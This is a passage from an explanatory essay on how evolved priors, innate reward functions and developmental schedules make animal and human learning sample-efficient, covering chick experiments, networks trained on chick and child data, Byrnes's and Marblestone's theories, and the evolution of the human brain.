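Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on chicks in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. Eight chicks spent four days in a chamber whose walls displayed a single moving object that was never hidden. The object then moved behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more of the next minute near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight chicks succeeded.

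In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where object permanence was false. Whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other, and the chicks saw this thousands of times. When tested, they still waited where the object had disappeared, just like four chicks raised in a normal world. The object's movements were perfectly predictable, but the chicks apparently couldn't learn the rule. This is the drawback of a strong prior, as in the toy example of a learner whose 1,024 hypotheses leave out the correct one.

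Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. There is good evidence that chicks don't learn it from seeing things vanish and return, although the groups were small. It is less clear how much the chicks know. An innate rule such as "approach whatever last covered the object" would produce all of these results, and it is much narrower than a general understanding that objects persist. Experience also matters, since chicks in earlier work that watched objects jump from place to place developed impaired object permanence.

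Blumberg and Adolph's argument challenges the human evidence for core knowledge, much of which comes from where infants look and for how long. If the cortex doesn't yet control the eyes, a newborn's gaze is weak evidence of what the cortex represents. Still, the cortex might represent objects before it can control movement. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* reports that infants of four to six months already have separate cortical regions that respond more to faces or to natural scenes. But by then they have been awake for more than 5 million seconds, so learning could also explain these responses.

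### Neural networks in the chick's chamber

Core knowledge would be less necessary if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the same abilities from the same experience. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, which ran the object permanence experiments, has tested whether neural networks can do this.

The benchmark for the networks was an experiment in which 35 chicks spent their first week with one virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks chose between this object and an unfamiliar one, shown from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. They recognised their object from the new angles, even when, pixel by pixel, the new view resembled the familiar one less than the unfamiliar object did.

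Pandey, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 10,000 images of what an animal would see as it moved around. They trained convolutional networks on these images without labels, froze the networks' weights, and trained a simple classifier to use the networks' outputs to tell the two objects apart. The five training methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent on new views, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

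Networks with random weights also scored above chance. An untrained network with 10 layers scored 60.1 percent, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1 percent. The best training method improved the 10-layer network by 28.8 percentage points, to 88.9 percent, but improved the 34-layer network by only 4.2 points. Architecture and learning could therefore partly replace each other, as one would expect if an evolved prior reduces the data needed for learning.

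Convolutional networks have a built-in prior for images, so their results don't show whether a more general learner could do the same. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) used vision transformers, which don't assume any spatial structure in an image. They trained these networks to produce similar outputs for images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other. After 80,000 images, transformers of every size did about as well as the chicks or better. The smallest did worse than the rest, however, and convolutional networks scored 7.3 points higher than the transformers.

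Those 80,000 images amount to just over two hours of looking at ten images per second, although the networks went through them 100 times. Pandey, Wood and Wood estimate that a newborn's visual system receives 430,000 images in its first day, assuming that it also learns from ten images per second and that the animal sleeps half the time. A chick would then get about 3 million images in its training week. The comparison is rough, but the networks didn't need more visual data than the chick had for this task.

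The classifier makes the comparison less fair. In the main tests, it trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, whereas the chicks had no labels and spent their first week seeing one object from one range. With labels from only one range, the convolutional networks did worse but still scored above chance, and the transformers did about as well as the chicks.

Artificial agents that have to act for themselves provide a stricter test. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Wood's laboratory raised such agents in the virtual chamber. They learned to stay near their object, much as chicks do when they imprint, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles. The networks' success at recognising objects therefore didn't carry over to agents that also have to choose where to go.

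The most detailed follow-up, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, asks whether networks can learn to group new objects by shape. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour. After training on 80,000 views of a single object, all but the smallest transformers grouped them by shape. What mattered was seeing many views in a natural order:

- Shuffling the images prevented transformers and convolutional networks alike from learning shape.
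- Keeping the simulated animal's head still, or making it teleport between locations, mostly prevented transformers from learning shape robustly. Convolutional networks still learned it.
- Of ten extra transformers trained with free movement, nine learned shape. Of another ten trained without views that changed in depth, four did.

These results weaken the argument that an animal's early experience is too poor to learn from. An animal can get a lot of data from a single object by moving around it. But the transformers had priors too. Their training objective treated images close together in time as related, and the researchers artificially altered the training images. In tests on video from cameras worn by adults, transformers trained without these alterations never learned to group by shape. Of the alterations, only removing colour or changing it at random helped.

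Pandey, Wood and Wood were able to replace the alterations with a simulated eye that sees colour only near the centre of its view, roughly as human eyes do. Part of the evolved prior for vision may therefore be in the eye rather than the brain. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* generalises this into a theory that the body supplies structured experience to a flexible brain that starts with no specialised knowledge. The theory is plausible for object recognition, where networks have learned from the same views as chicks, but it has been tested much less for number or object permanence.

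### Training data from before birth

Object permanence could be learned even if it is present at hatching. Wood and colleagues point out that each wave of activity crossing the retina before birth resembles a simple object, because it has a boundary, stays in one piece and moves along a continuous path. A developing visual system could learn from thousands of these waves that the world contains such objects.

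Wood and colleagues propose a learning rule that strengthens a connection according to the relative timing of activity in the two neurons it joins. The rule favours patterns that persist over time. In simulations, networks that combined it with retinal waves developed useful priors for vision. The researchers speculate that a critical period then ends and the relevant connections stop changing, which would explain why thousands of impossible events had no effect on the chicks.

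On this account the genome stores instructions for generating the waves and a rule for learning from them, rather than the fact that objects persist. The instructions and the rule could both be short compared with the connections they produce. The animal acquires the knowledge by learning during its lifetime, but from data that evolution supplied, so people who call the knowledge innate and people who call it learned would be describing the same process. Engineers can try something similar by training a network on artificial data before real data.

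Researchers don't know how much of an animal's early knowledge comes from these waves. Sharma and colleagues observed that some columns in the visual cortex form even without early input from the retina, which suggests that the waves aren't the only source of order. A direct test would be to disrupt the waves before hatching and see whether chicks still wait at the right screen.

### Learning from a child's own input

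Researchers can't control what a child experiences, but they can record it and train a network on the recording. The best-known example is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024). The training data were 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said. The network learned to match images with the words that accompanied them. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the matching picture 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

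The network had no innate knowledge of objects or of how words work, so some early word learning evidently doesn't need it. But matching common nouns to pictures is a small part of what a two-year-old can do with language, and the transcripts had already divided the speech into words. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) describes a larger collection of recordings from many children. Networks improved when trained on more of this video, but they still did worse than networks trained on images people had selected for training, especially at vision.

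Language allows a more direct comparison of data. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that people need 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language, below Patel's figure of 200 million by adulthood, and say that language models trained on so little are less impressive. BabyLM, a competition for training language models on at most 100 million words, measures how much improved methods can narrow the gap between models and people. In its 2024 round, the best entries changed the architecture and the training objective, and performance rose strongly with training computation. None of the entries that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

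The link with computation suggests that part of people's advantage could come from learning more from each sentence, rather than from knowing anything about grammar in advance. A competition entry can go through its 100 million words many times, and a child's brain may also do a lot of processing for each word it hears.

If a network learns an ability from a child's data, the ability doesn't require innate knowledge of that subject, though children might still have such knowledge. A network that fails may instead lack a better learning rule, the chance to act and ask questions, or touch and other senses that the camera doesn't record, so failure alone is weak evidence for core knowledge. Griffiths and colleagues take data inefficiency as evidence that language models lack humanlike inductive biases, but those biases could lie in the architecture or the learning rule rather than in knowledge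 of any subject.

Pretraining can supply some of these biases. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks already trained on suitable tasks can learn new rules from a few examples, which networks starting from random weights often can't do. Adults have a comparable advantage from years of experience, so their fast learning is a poor guide to what evolution provided.

### A video game without familiar cues

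Adults' priors, whether evolved or learned, can save them a lot of time on a new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple game with ladders to climb, hazards to avoid and a key to collect. People usually finished it in under two minutes. When the researchers changed the game's appearance to hide familiar cues but kept its underlying structure the same, players took more than 20 minutes.

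Changing the game's appearance had little effect on an AI program that learned to play by trial and error, because the program started with no expectations about ladders or keys. For people, the most important priors were general assumptions, such as that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

The 18 minutes or more that these priors saved cannot simply be credited to evolution, because the players were adults who had spent years handling objects and had probably played other games. They had to learn what a key is for, for example. The expectation that the world contains distinct objects is more likely to be an evolved prior, given the results from chicks, but people also have a whole childhood in which to learn or strengthen it. To divide the saving between evolution and childhood, researchers would need players who had grown up without the relevant experience,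 and controlled rearing is impossible with people.

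## Innate reward functions and developmental schedules

The template that draws a newly hatched chick toward faces contains almost no information about hens, but it affects what the chick looks at and therefore what it learns. Adam Marblestone suspects that much of what evolution contributed to human learning works this way.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that different areas of the brain learn to reduce different kinds of error, measured by loss functions that change as the brain develops. An infant's visual system might learn simple contrasts first and faces a little later. An infant could learn a huge number of things from experience, but a general-purpose algorithm won't necessarily learn the ones a human needs, or learn them in a useful order.

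Marblestone returned to the idea in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He said machine learning researchers tend to like mathematically simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next token. His "hunch" is that evolution built many specific loss functions instead.

This could save data for the same reason that evolution searches faster when partial solutions raise fitness. If a baby's brain gets one training signal for recognising a hand and a later one for working out where someone is looking, the baby can learn the two skills one at a time instead of having to get both right at once.

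Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that learns in stages like these. The model starts with an innate detector for events in which one object sets another moving, and it labels the object that causes the motion as a hand. It then learns to read gaze, using the assumption that people tend to look toward hands. A child who can read gaze can learn to attend to what an adult is attending to, which helps with imitation.

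The hypothesis would also help explain how a small genome can do so much. Patel observes that a reward function can be a single line of computer code. A thousand lines of 50 characters each take up 50 kilobytes, less than 1 percent of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. Marblestone's account requires more than reward functions, because a rule about spiders is useless without circuits that can detect spiders, and those circuits take up room in the genome too. He thinks the need for such circuits explains why the hypothalamus and brainstem have so many types of neuron, because their surface proteins let the right ones recognise each other and connect without learning.

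### How a reward can refer to something not yet learned

Byrnes calls the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller regions the Steering Subsystem. It can produce reflexes without the cortex. For example, a mouse runs when it sees a dark shape expanding overhead, which is how a diving bird looks from below. The Steering Subsystem also sends the rest of the brain rewards and other training signals. A reward for reproduction alone would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals also get rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and exploration.

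The Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent a diving bird, so it can't wire those neurons to the circuit for running away. Byrnes therefore places the innate visual detectors in the brainstem, mainly in the superior colliculus, where they respond to simple patterns of shape and movement.

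But people also have strong feelings about things that no innate detector could pick up. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Nothing in the genome refers to scientists, and neurons come to represent them only through learning, which raises the question of how an innate reward can depend on those neurons.

Byrnes gives his answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and it is easiest to follow with spiders:

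1. Something small and dark skitters toward you. An innate detector responds, and the Steering Subsystem makes you flinch and sends out a negative reward.
2. A group of neurons in the part of the brain that learns, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, learns to predict flinches. Its inputs include the concepts that the cortex has learned. Each flinch is a training example, which strengthens connections from neurons whose activity predicted it and weakens connections that didn't help.
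3. After enough flinches, activity in the neurons that represent spiders predicts a flinch. Those neurons also become active when someone says the word "spider", so the word alone now sets off the Thought Assessor.
4. The Thought Assessor sends its output back to the Steering Subsystem, which can react as if its own detector had responded. You shudder when someone tells you there is a spider on your back, although you haven't seen or felt one.

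The genome has to specify only the detector, the reaction, and a predictor with access to learned concepts. The detector can be crude. Even if it misses a motionless spider and responds to a centipede, it will provide enough correct examples for the predictor to learn from.

The scheme could go wrong if you are daydreaming about a holiday when the spider appears, because the Thought Assessor might learn to predict flinches from thoughts of holidays. Byrnes suggests that the Steering Subsystem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, and that the Thought Assessor learns only while you are attending to what you see. This restriction on learning should also stop harmless conversations about spiders from gradually erasing the reaction.

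Social feelings are harder to explain, because they often depend on what someone else feels. Byrnes proposes that noticing another person briefly disconnects part of the cortex from signals about your own body. The Steering Subsystem then treats any feeling represented there at that moment as the other person's. He uses this mechanism to explain both compassion and the wish to be liked, which could account for Marblestone's embarrassment.

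### What researchers have observed

The innate detectors have the most direct support, including the experiments on chicks and newborns. *A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012) reviews further evidence from primates, which implicates the superior colliculus in detecting snakes and emotional faces. Byrnes allows that a neighbouring structure might do some of this detecting.

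There is also good evidence that the hypothalamus produces social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again.

The evidence for Thought Assessors is less direct. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. This arrangement could train many predictors separately. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note came out closer to a remembered song or further from it. The bird's reward therefore depends on a song that it learned from a tutor and that isn't in its genome. So the reference problem has at least one solution in a real brain, although copying a stored song is much simpler than judging how a respected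 colleague feels.

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors and somewhat less so about the role of attention. He calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative. Even for the parts he trusts, he is partly guessing where they are in the brain. He thinks the predictors are mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions, and he doesn't know how the brain would switch their learning on and off. Marblestone, who admires the theory, says it is far from validated in its details.

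### Schedules as a curriculum

Marblestone's hypothesis also concerns when the brain learns each thing. The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from sensitive periods, stretches of development when experience changes a brain area much more easily than later.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut and later recorded from its visual cortex. Closing the eye for just a few days in the fourth or fifth week of life left far fewer neurons responding to it. In adult cats, closing an eye for more than a year had no detectable effect, so what the cortex learned from the same input depended on the cat's age.

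Later work, much of it by Takao Hensch, found that this period opens when certain inhibitory neurons mature. It closes partly because a mesh of molecules forms around those neurons, and dissolving the mesh in adult rats makes their visual cortex easier to change again. Genes control much of this timing, but experience affects it too. Raising animals in the dark delays the end of the period.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe sensitive periods in AI terms as a schedule for the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each example changes a network. They also give examples of what infants lose as they specialise. At 6 months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as they can human faces, but by 9 months they have largely lost this ability for monkey faces. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at distinguishing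 the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of other languages.

Other parts of the schedule make early learning easier. Newborns see only coarse detail, and their muscles tend to move in groups, which leaves fewer movements to choose among. Sensory areas of the cortex mature well before the prefrontal areas involved in planning, so the prefrontal areas can learn from inputs that are already fairly stable. Infants prefer to look at sequences of intermediate complexity, which keeps them away from material that is too simple or too hard to teach them much.

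It is hard to say how much data this apparent curriculum saves. Hubel and Wiesel showed that timing can change what a brain learns, but not that the normal timing is best. Sensitive periods may also exist for another reason, such as protecting earlier learning from later disruption.

Human children depend on adults for years, which burdens both the children and their parents. This long childhood gives a child much more experience to learn from, which helps explain how much adults know. But because it increases the total amount of data, it can't by itself explain why people need so little of it.

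### Evolving the whole schedule

Dupoux and colleagues think engineers could obtain a developmental programme by searching for one. They propose an AI system in which System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls the other two. System M selects their inputs, adjusts their rewards and learning, and switches them between modes such as exploring, planning and replaying memories. System M itself stays fixed throughout the AI's life, much like Byrnes's Steering Subsystem.

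A set of numbers, φ, acts as the genome and specifies System M and the starting states of A and B. In the inner loop, M controls how A and B learn from an environment. A fitness function scores the system at the end of its life, and the outer loop uses the scores to improve φ. People design only the fitness function and the environments.

Byrnes's objection that each trial takes too long applies here too, because the outer loop gets only one data point per life. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points, or at least a trillion in all. If each life took 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's lifetime anchor, a million lives would take 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,500 times the 4 × 10^26 FLOP extrapolated earlier for the largest training runs of 2026, but a hundred-billionth of the evolution anchor.

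Simpler learners and environments would reduce the computation required, and Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with easy environments and making them more varied over time. Many of the signals that System M needs, such as a preference for faces, are also simple to compute. Even so, Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Nobody has built the full system, so the proposal describes what an outer search would involve but doesn't show that it would work.

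### Do evolved rewards speed up learning?

Researchers have tested a smaller version of the idea by searching for reward functions alone. An animal's senses provide far more information than its number of offspring does, but that information isn't labelled as good or bad. The book chapter *Learning and evolution* cites simulations by Ackley and Littman (1991) as early evidence that evolution can turn what an animal senses into a training signal. In these simulations, evolution supplied judgements of how promising a situation was, which animals normally have to learn.

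In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched for the underlying rewards instead. Their simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their locations changed from one life to the next. Eating satisfied the animal's hunger for one step, and fitness was the number of steps it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat.

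The animal learned by a standard method, Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal lost an extra 0.04 per step when it was also thirsty. Many reward functions of this kind led to higher fitness than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of them penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because when avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the animal spent its time near the water and ate too little.

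A likely reason is that the penalty gives faster feedback. With it, drinking improves the reward immediately, whereas without it, drinking is rewarded only after the animal has crossed the grid and eaten, and Q-learning needs many trips to link that reward to the drink. The reward function also works wherever the food and water are, so the outer search captures what all the environments have in common, and the animal learns the locations during its lifetime.

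Specifying one of 3,240 reward functions takes fewer than 12 bits. But testing each function for just one lifetime would take 243 million time steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lifetimes, so a very short prior again took a long search to find. Better search methods exist. An evolutionary search given the same two inputs found a better reward function because it wasn't limited to a fixed list. Barto (2010) calculated how fitness changes as the reward function changes, and used this to improve random reward functions step by step until they performed well.

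According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, searching for reward functions is most useful when environments vary, when they change during an animal's life, or when lives are short. In these conditions, an animal has little time to learn for itself what matters. More recently, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) let rewards evolve in a simulated population whose members were born and died. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, presumably because animals survived regardless of what they found rewarding. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food.

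These worlds are very small, so the experiments show that a reward can speed up learning but not how much of the human advantage it explains. Curiosity rewards have worked on a larger scale. In Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from the score gets almost no feedback. A curiosity reward helps by giving the program credit for reaching unfamiliar situations. DeepMind's Agent57, which used such rewards, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used set, but it needed years' worth of play and learned far more slowly than a person.

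### Rewards or a better algorithm?

Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, attributes people's sample efficiency mostly to the learning algorithm rather than to rewards. He expects the missing ingredient in AI to be a better form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. He is interested in rewards mainly because they explain what people want.

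The spider example partly supports Byrnes. A flinch signals to the brain that something nearby matters, but fear can spread to the word "spider" only because the cortex has already learned a concept that connects the word to the animal. The innate signal provides a label, and the learning algorithm does most of the generalising.

Language is also hard to square with Marblestone's view. An innate interest in speech helps a child pick out speech from all the other sounds in a house. A language model doesn't need that help because its training data is nearly all language, yet it still needs far more words than the child does. Marblestone could reply that other innate signals teach a child which sentences matter, or what the speaker is looking at, while next-token prediction weights every token equally. That may be right, but nobody has shown that adding such signals would let a model learn from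 as few words as a child.

Byrnes also notes that the telencephalon, which consists mostly of regions that learn from scratch, makes up 87 percent of the human brain, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's and 22 percent of a frog's. These proportions suggest that flexible intelligence requires a large learning system. They are weaker evidence about rewards, because a few kilobytes of good reward code wouldn't need much brain tissue.

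Marblestone doesn't claim that rewards are the whole explanation. In the interview with Patel, he also suggests that each area of the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. With three signals, such as a sight, a sound and a touch, there are 12 ways to predict one or two of them from one or both of the others, whereas a language model learns only to predict what comes next. The cortex could therefore learn more from each experience, though not 12 times as much, because the 12 problems overlap. If the cortex does this, the advantage comes from a general loss function, which is closer to a learning algorithm than to a list of instincts.

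If Marblestone is right, engineers still have to find or build the rewards. A curiosity reward is compact, and engineers have already found useful versions. Rewards that natural selection tuned to the details of human life may be much harder to recreate. Designing them by hand, learning them from people or running an outer search would each take work or computation. Engineers don't necessarily need every reward that humans have, though.

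### Which rewards general intelligence needs

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need some kind of curiosity, at least early in training, when it doesn't know enough to see why new information is useful. Later, a system that wanted to invent a better solar cell could seek out new information because it had learned that doing so helps.

Curiosity alone may be too undirected, since a system rewarded for finding patterns could study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. Byrnes therefore suspects that an AGI would also need an innate tendency to attend to useful things such as human language or technology. This wouldn't be hard to supply, since existing software can already tell whether a sound is speech. The AGI might also need signals that help organise its learning system, though Byrnes describes these signals only vaguely.

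He considers hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and all the social instincts optional. His main evidence is that people with very different social instincts can still be highly intelligent. Some psychopaths, for example, understand other people well and make elaborate plans while apparently feeling little compassion or guilt.

These cases make it unlikely that general intelligence depends on a typical set of social instincts, but they are weaker evidence that it needs no social instincts at all. Byrnes thinks such people have the same basic circuits as everyone else, but with some drives much weaker. These people also grew up among others who talked to them and taught them. Even a purely selfish interest in other people could help a child learn from them.

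A reward that isn't needed for intelligence can also affect how an AGI behaves. Byrnes thinks developers who leave out the social instincts could build a very capable system that has no concern for people. He thinks they would have to work out how those instincts function or find a safe substitute, and nobody yet knows how to do either.

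## How quickly the human brain evolved from a primate one

Most of the evolved prior is much older than our species, and chicks, kittens and mice have their own versions of parts of it. But only people build rockets, so something important must have changed after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Because that is a short time for evolution, people often infer that the change was simple, mainly a larger brain, and that general intelligence is therefore mostly a matter of scale.

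### Counting neurons

For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. When the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior researchers in 2007 where the number came from, none of them could name a source. Counts from thin slices of brain are unreliable because neurons lie much closer together in some places than in others. Herculano-Houzel avoids this problem by dissolving the tissue into what BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* describes as a "brain soup", in which the cell nuclei survive and mix evenly. A stain marks the nuclei that belong to neurons, so she can calculate the total from counts of a few small samples.

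In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports an average of 86 billion neurons for adult men, with 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. To find out whether this is unusual, she worked out how brain mass grows with the number of neurons in other animals:

rodents: mass ∝ neurons^1.55

primates: mass ∝ neurons^1.06

Across rodent species, a brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times as heavy, whereas across primate species it is only 11 times as heavy. Rodents with more neurons also have larger ones, while primates' neurons stay about the same size on average.

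The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while the capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion. If each brain grew to 1.5 kilograms, the human size, the capybara's would be 20 times as heavy and have about 7 times as many neurons, or 11 billion. The capuchin's would be 29 times as heavy and have about 24 times as many, or about 90 billion, which is close to the human figure. Herculano-Houzel's predictions, based on several rodent and primate species, are 12 billion neurons for a rodent brain of that size and 93 billion for a primate brain.

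The match is worse for the cortex, where the primate rule predicts 25 billion neurons and people have 16 billion, though this is still more than any other primate has. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees, and adds that the prefrontal region holds the same share of neurons in people as in other primates. The number of neurons in the whole brain is a poor guide to intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum.

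The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the estimate comes from only four men, whose brains place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women, using the same method, implies an average of 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the second count, still defends the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025).

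The women's brains were also lighter, averaging 1.29 kilograms. For a brain of that size, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion. The observed average was 67 billion, so the human brain clearly follows something like the primate rule, even if the exact agreement in the first four brains was partly luck.

### Threefold growth in 100,000 generations

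Human brains are more than three times as large as those of chimpanzees. Australopithecines, the upright-walking apes from which our genus *Homo* descends, had brains about as large as expected for apes of their body size. According to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, brain size began to rise steeply when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. If brain volume tripled over three million years, at 29 years per generation, it grew by an average of 0.001 percent in each of about 100,000 generations.

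Researchers have long disagreed about whether this growth was gradual. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge's view that each species hardly changed, and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species did better.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied the skulls of 285 individuals from the past seven million years. They tested whether brains grew over time within a species and, separately, whether later species had larger brains than earlier ones after allowing for body size, two questions that earlier work had often mixed up. They found growth within species but no separate trend between them. The growth within species was faster in later species, including our own, which would fit a feedback in which larger brains supported more culture and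 culture made larger brains more useful. Almost two-thirds of the skulls had no body-size estimate, so the researchers filled in plausible values, but the result held across a thousand versions of the data. An earlier analysis of 94 fossils, described in Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, also found mostly gradual growth within species, with some contribution from the replacement of smaller-brained species.

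It is less clear how strongly natural selection favoured larger brains. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared six models of evolution with the skulls of 63 fossil and 24 recent humans. Steady selection in one direction fit the skulls poorly. Random drift best explained the main change in the shape of the braincase, and models with little lasting change best explained its size. But each line of descent had at most six steps, and the method favours simpler models unless the data clearly require a more complicated one. Hubbe and Harvati accept that they may not have enough fossils to detect selection that acted in bursts.

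Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, calculated how far brain size would probably have drifted without any selection. The actual growth was 2.1 to 3.4 standard deviations beyond what they expected from drift alone, depending on the model, so selection was probably involved, though it could have been very weak. By their long-run estimate, which they think is too high, an individual with a 10 percent larger brain would have had only about 0.1 percent more offspring.

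Slow growth under weak selection suggests that each small increase in brain size was slightly useful. This kind of search is easier than the one in Hinton and Nowlan's model because partial progress improves fitness. However, skulls show only the brain's size and rough shape, so a change in how neurons learn could have happened suddenly at any point in those three million years without leaving a trace in the fossils.

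### What changed in the genes

Several of the known genetic changes began when a cell copied a stretch of DNA by mistake. The NOTCH2NL genes are partial copies of an older gene that helps control when stem cells in the developing brain stop dividing and become neurons. The copies delay that moment, so the stem cells multiply for longer and produce more neurons. ARHGAP11B, a partial copy of another gene, appeared about five million years ago, and a later change to a single DNA letter gave its protein a new ending. It also increases the number of cells that produce neurons. When Wieland Huttner's laboratory and its collaborators put this gene into marmosets, small monkeys with smooth brains, the fetuses grew a larger and more folded neocortex.

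SRGAP2C arose about 2.4 million years ago, around the time the brain began to grow steeply. Its protein interferes with the original gene's protein, so connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous. Franck Polleux's laboratory at Columbia University found that mice with SRGAP2C had more connections between areas of the cortex and were better at learning to tell sensations apart. This suggests that a human gene can improve learning without enlarging the brain.

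Other changes affected the DNA that controls when and where genes are active. Human accelerated regions are short stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of vertebrate or mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in our ancestors. Researchers have identified about 3,000. The first, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Chickens and chimpanzees differ at two of those letters, while chimpanzees and humans differ at 18. Many of these regions influence genes in the developing brain, though in most cases nobody knows what the human version does differently.

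Human brains also mature unusually slowly. In the prefrontal cortex, genes involved in building connections are most active at around age five in humans, compared with the first year of life in chimpanzees. Human neurons mature slowly even when transplanted into mice, so part of the timing must come from the cells themselves. This longer development gives experience more time to shape the brain, and it may require only small changes to an existing developmental schedule.

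### How much new design there was time for

If selection added a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain's design, as Worden assumes, 100,000 generations would yield 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Kimura's limit of one bit per generation would allow 100,000 bits, but for the entire body. The limit from Hledík and colleagues is too high to matter much here. At 20,000 bits per generation, their formula would allow 2 billion bits, a third of the genome's capacity.

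Comparing genomes gives a more useful upper limit. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes occurred in the human lineage. At two bits each, 17.5 million changes could hold 4.4 megabytes. Most are probably harmless accidents. If selection favored one in a hundred, which is a guess, and all of those affected the brain, the new design comes to 44 kilobytes. That is less than a thousandth of the 64 megabytes of DNA that mammals have conserved. Duplicated genes add little to the total, because it takes only about 100 bits to specify where a copied stretch begins, where it ends and where the copy goes.

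The step to the human brain was therefore probably small, but a small change can still be important. The altered letter in ARHGAP11B is two bits of information, and a better learning rule might take a few hundred. The small size of the step therefore doesn't favour "the same brain, but bigger" over "a bigger brain with a slightly different algorithm".

The last step also took a lot of computation by the standards of today's computers. Halving the earlier estimate for six million years of human ancestors gives about 10^36 FLOP for the last three million years, which is 2.5 billion times the computation extrapolated for the largest training runs of 2026. Engineers with an ape-like learner wouldn't need to repeat that search to make it bigger, but they might have to do some searching of their own if the step also included a change to the algorithm.

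### More than a bigger ape brain?

Neuron counts are the best evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, but they can't rule out changes in wiring, because counting the neurons involves dissolving the tissue into a soup, which destroys every connection. The stain used to identify neurons also doesn't distinguish one type from another. Herculano-Houzel accepts that rearrangements probably contribute to human thought alongside the number of neurons. Her examples are the relative sizes of cortical areas, the amount of wiring in the prefrontal region and the growth of particular parts of the cerebellum. The neuroscientist Asif Ghazanfar objects to the whole approach, arguing that mammalian brains "are not simply differently sized versions of the same thing" and that finding out what is special about ours requires comparing how the brains of many species develop.

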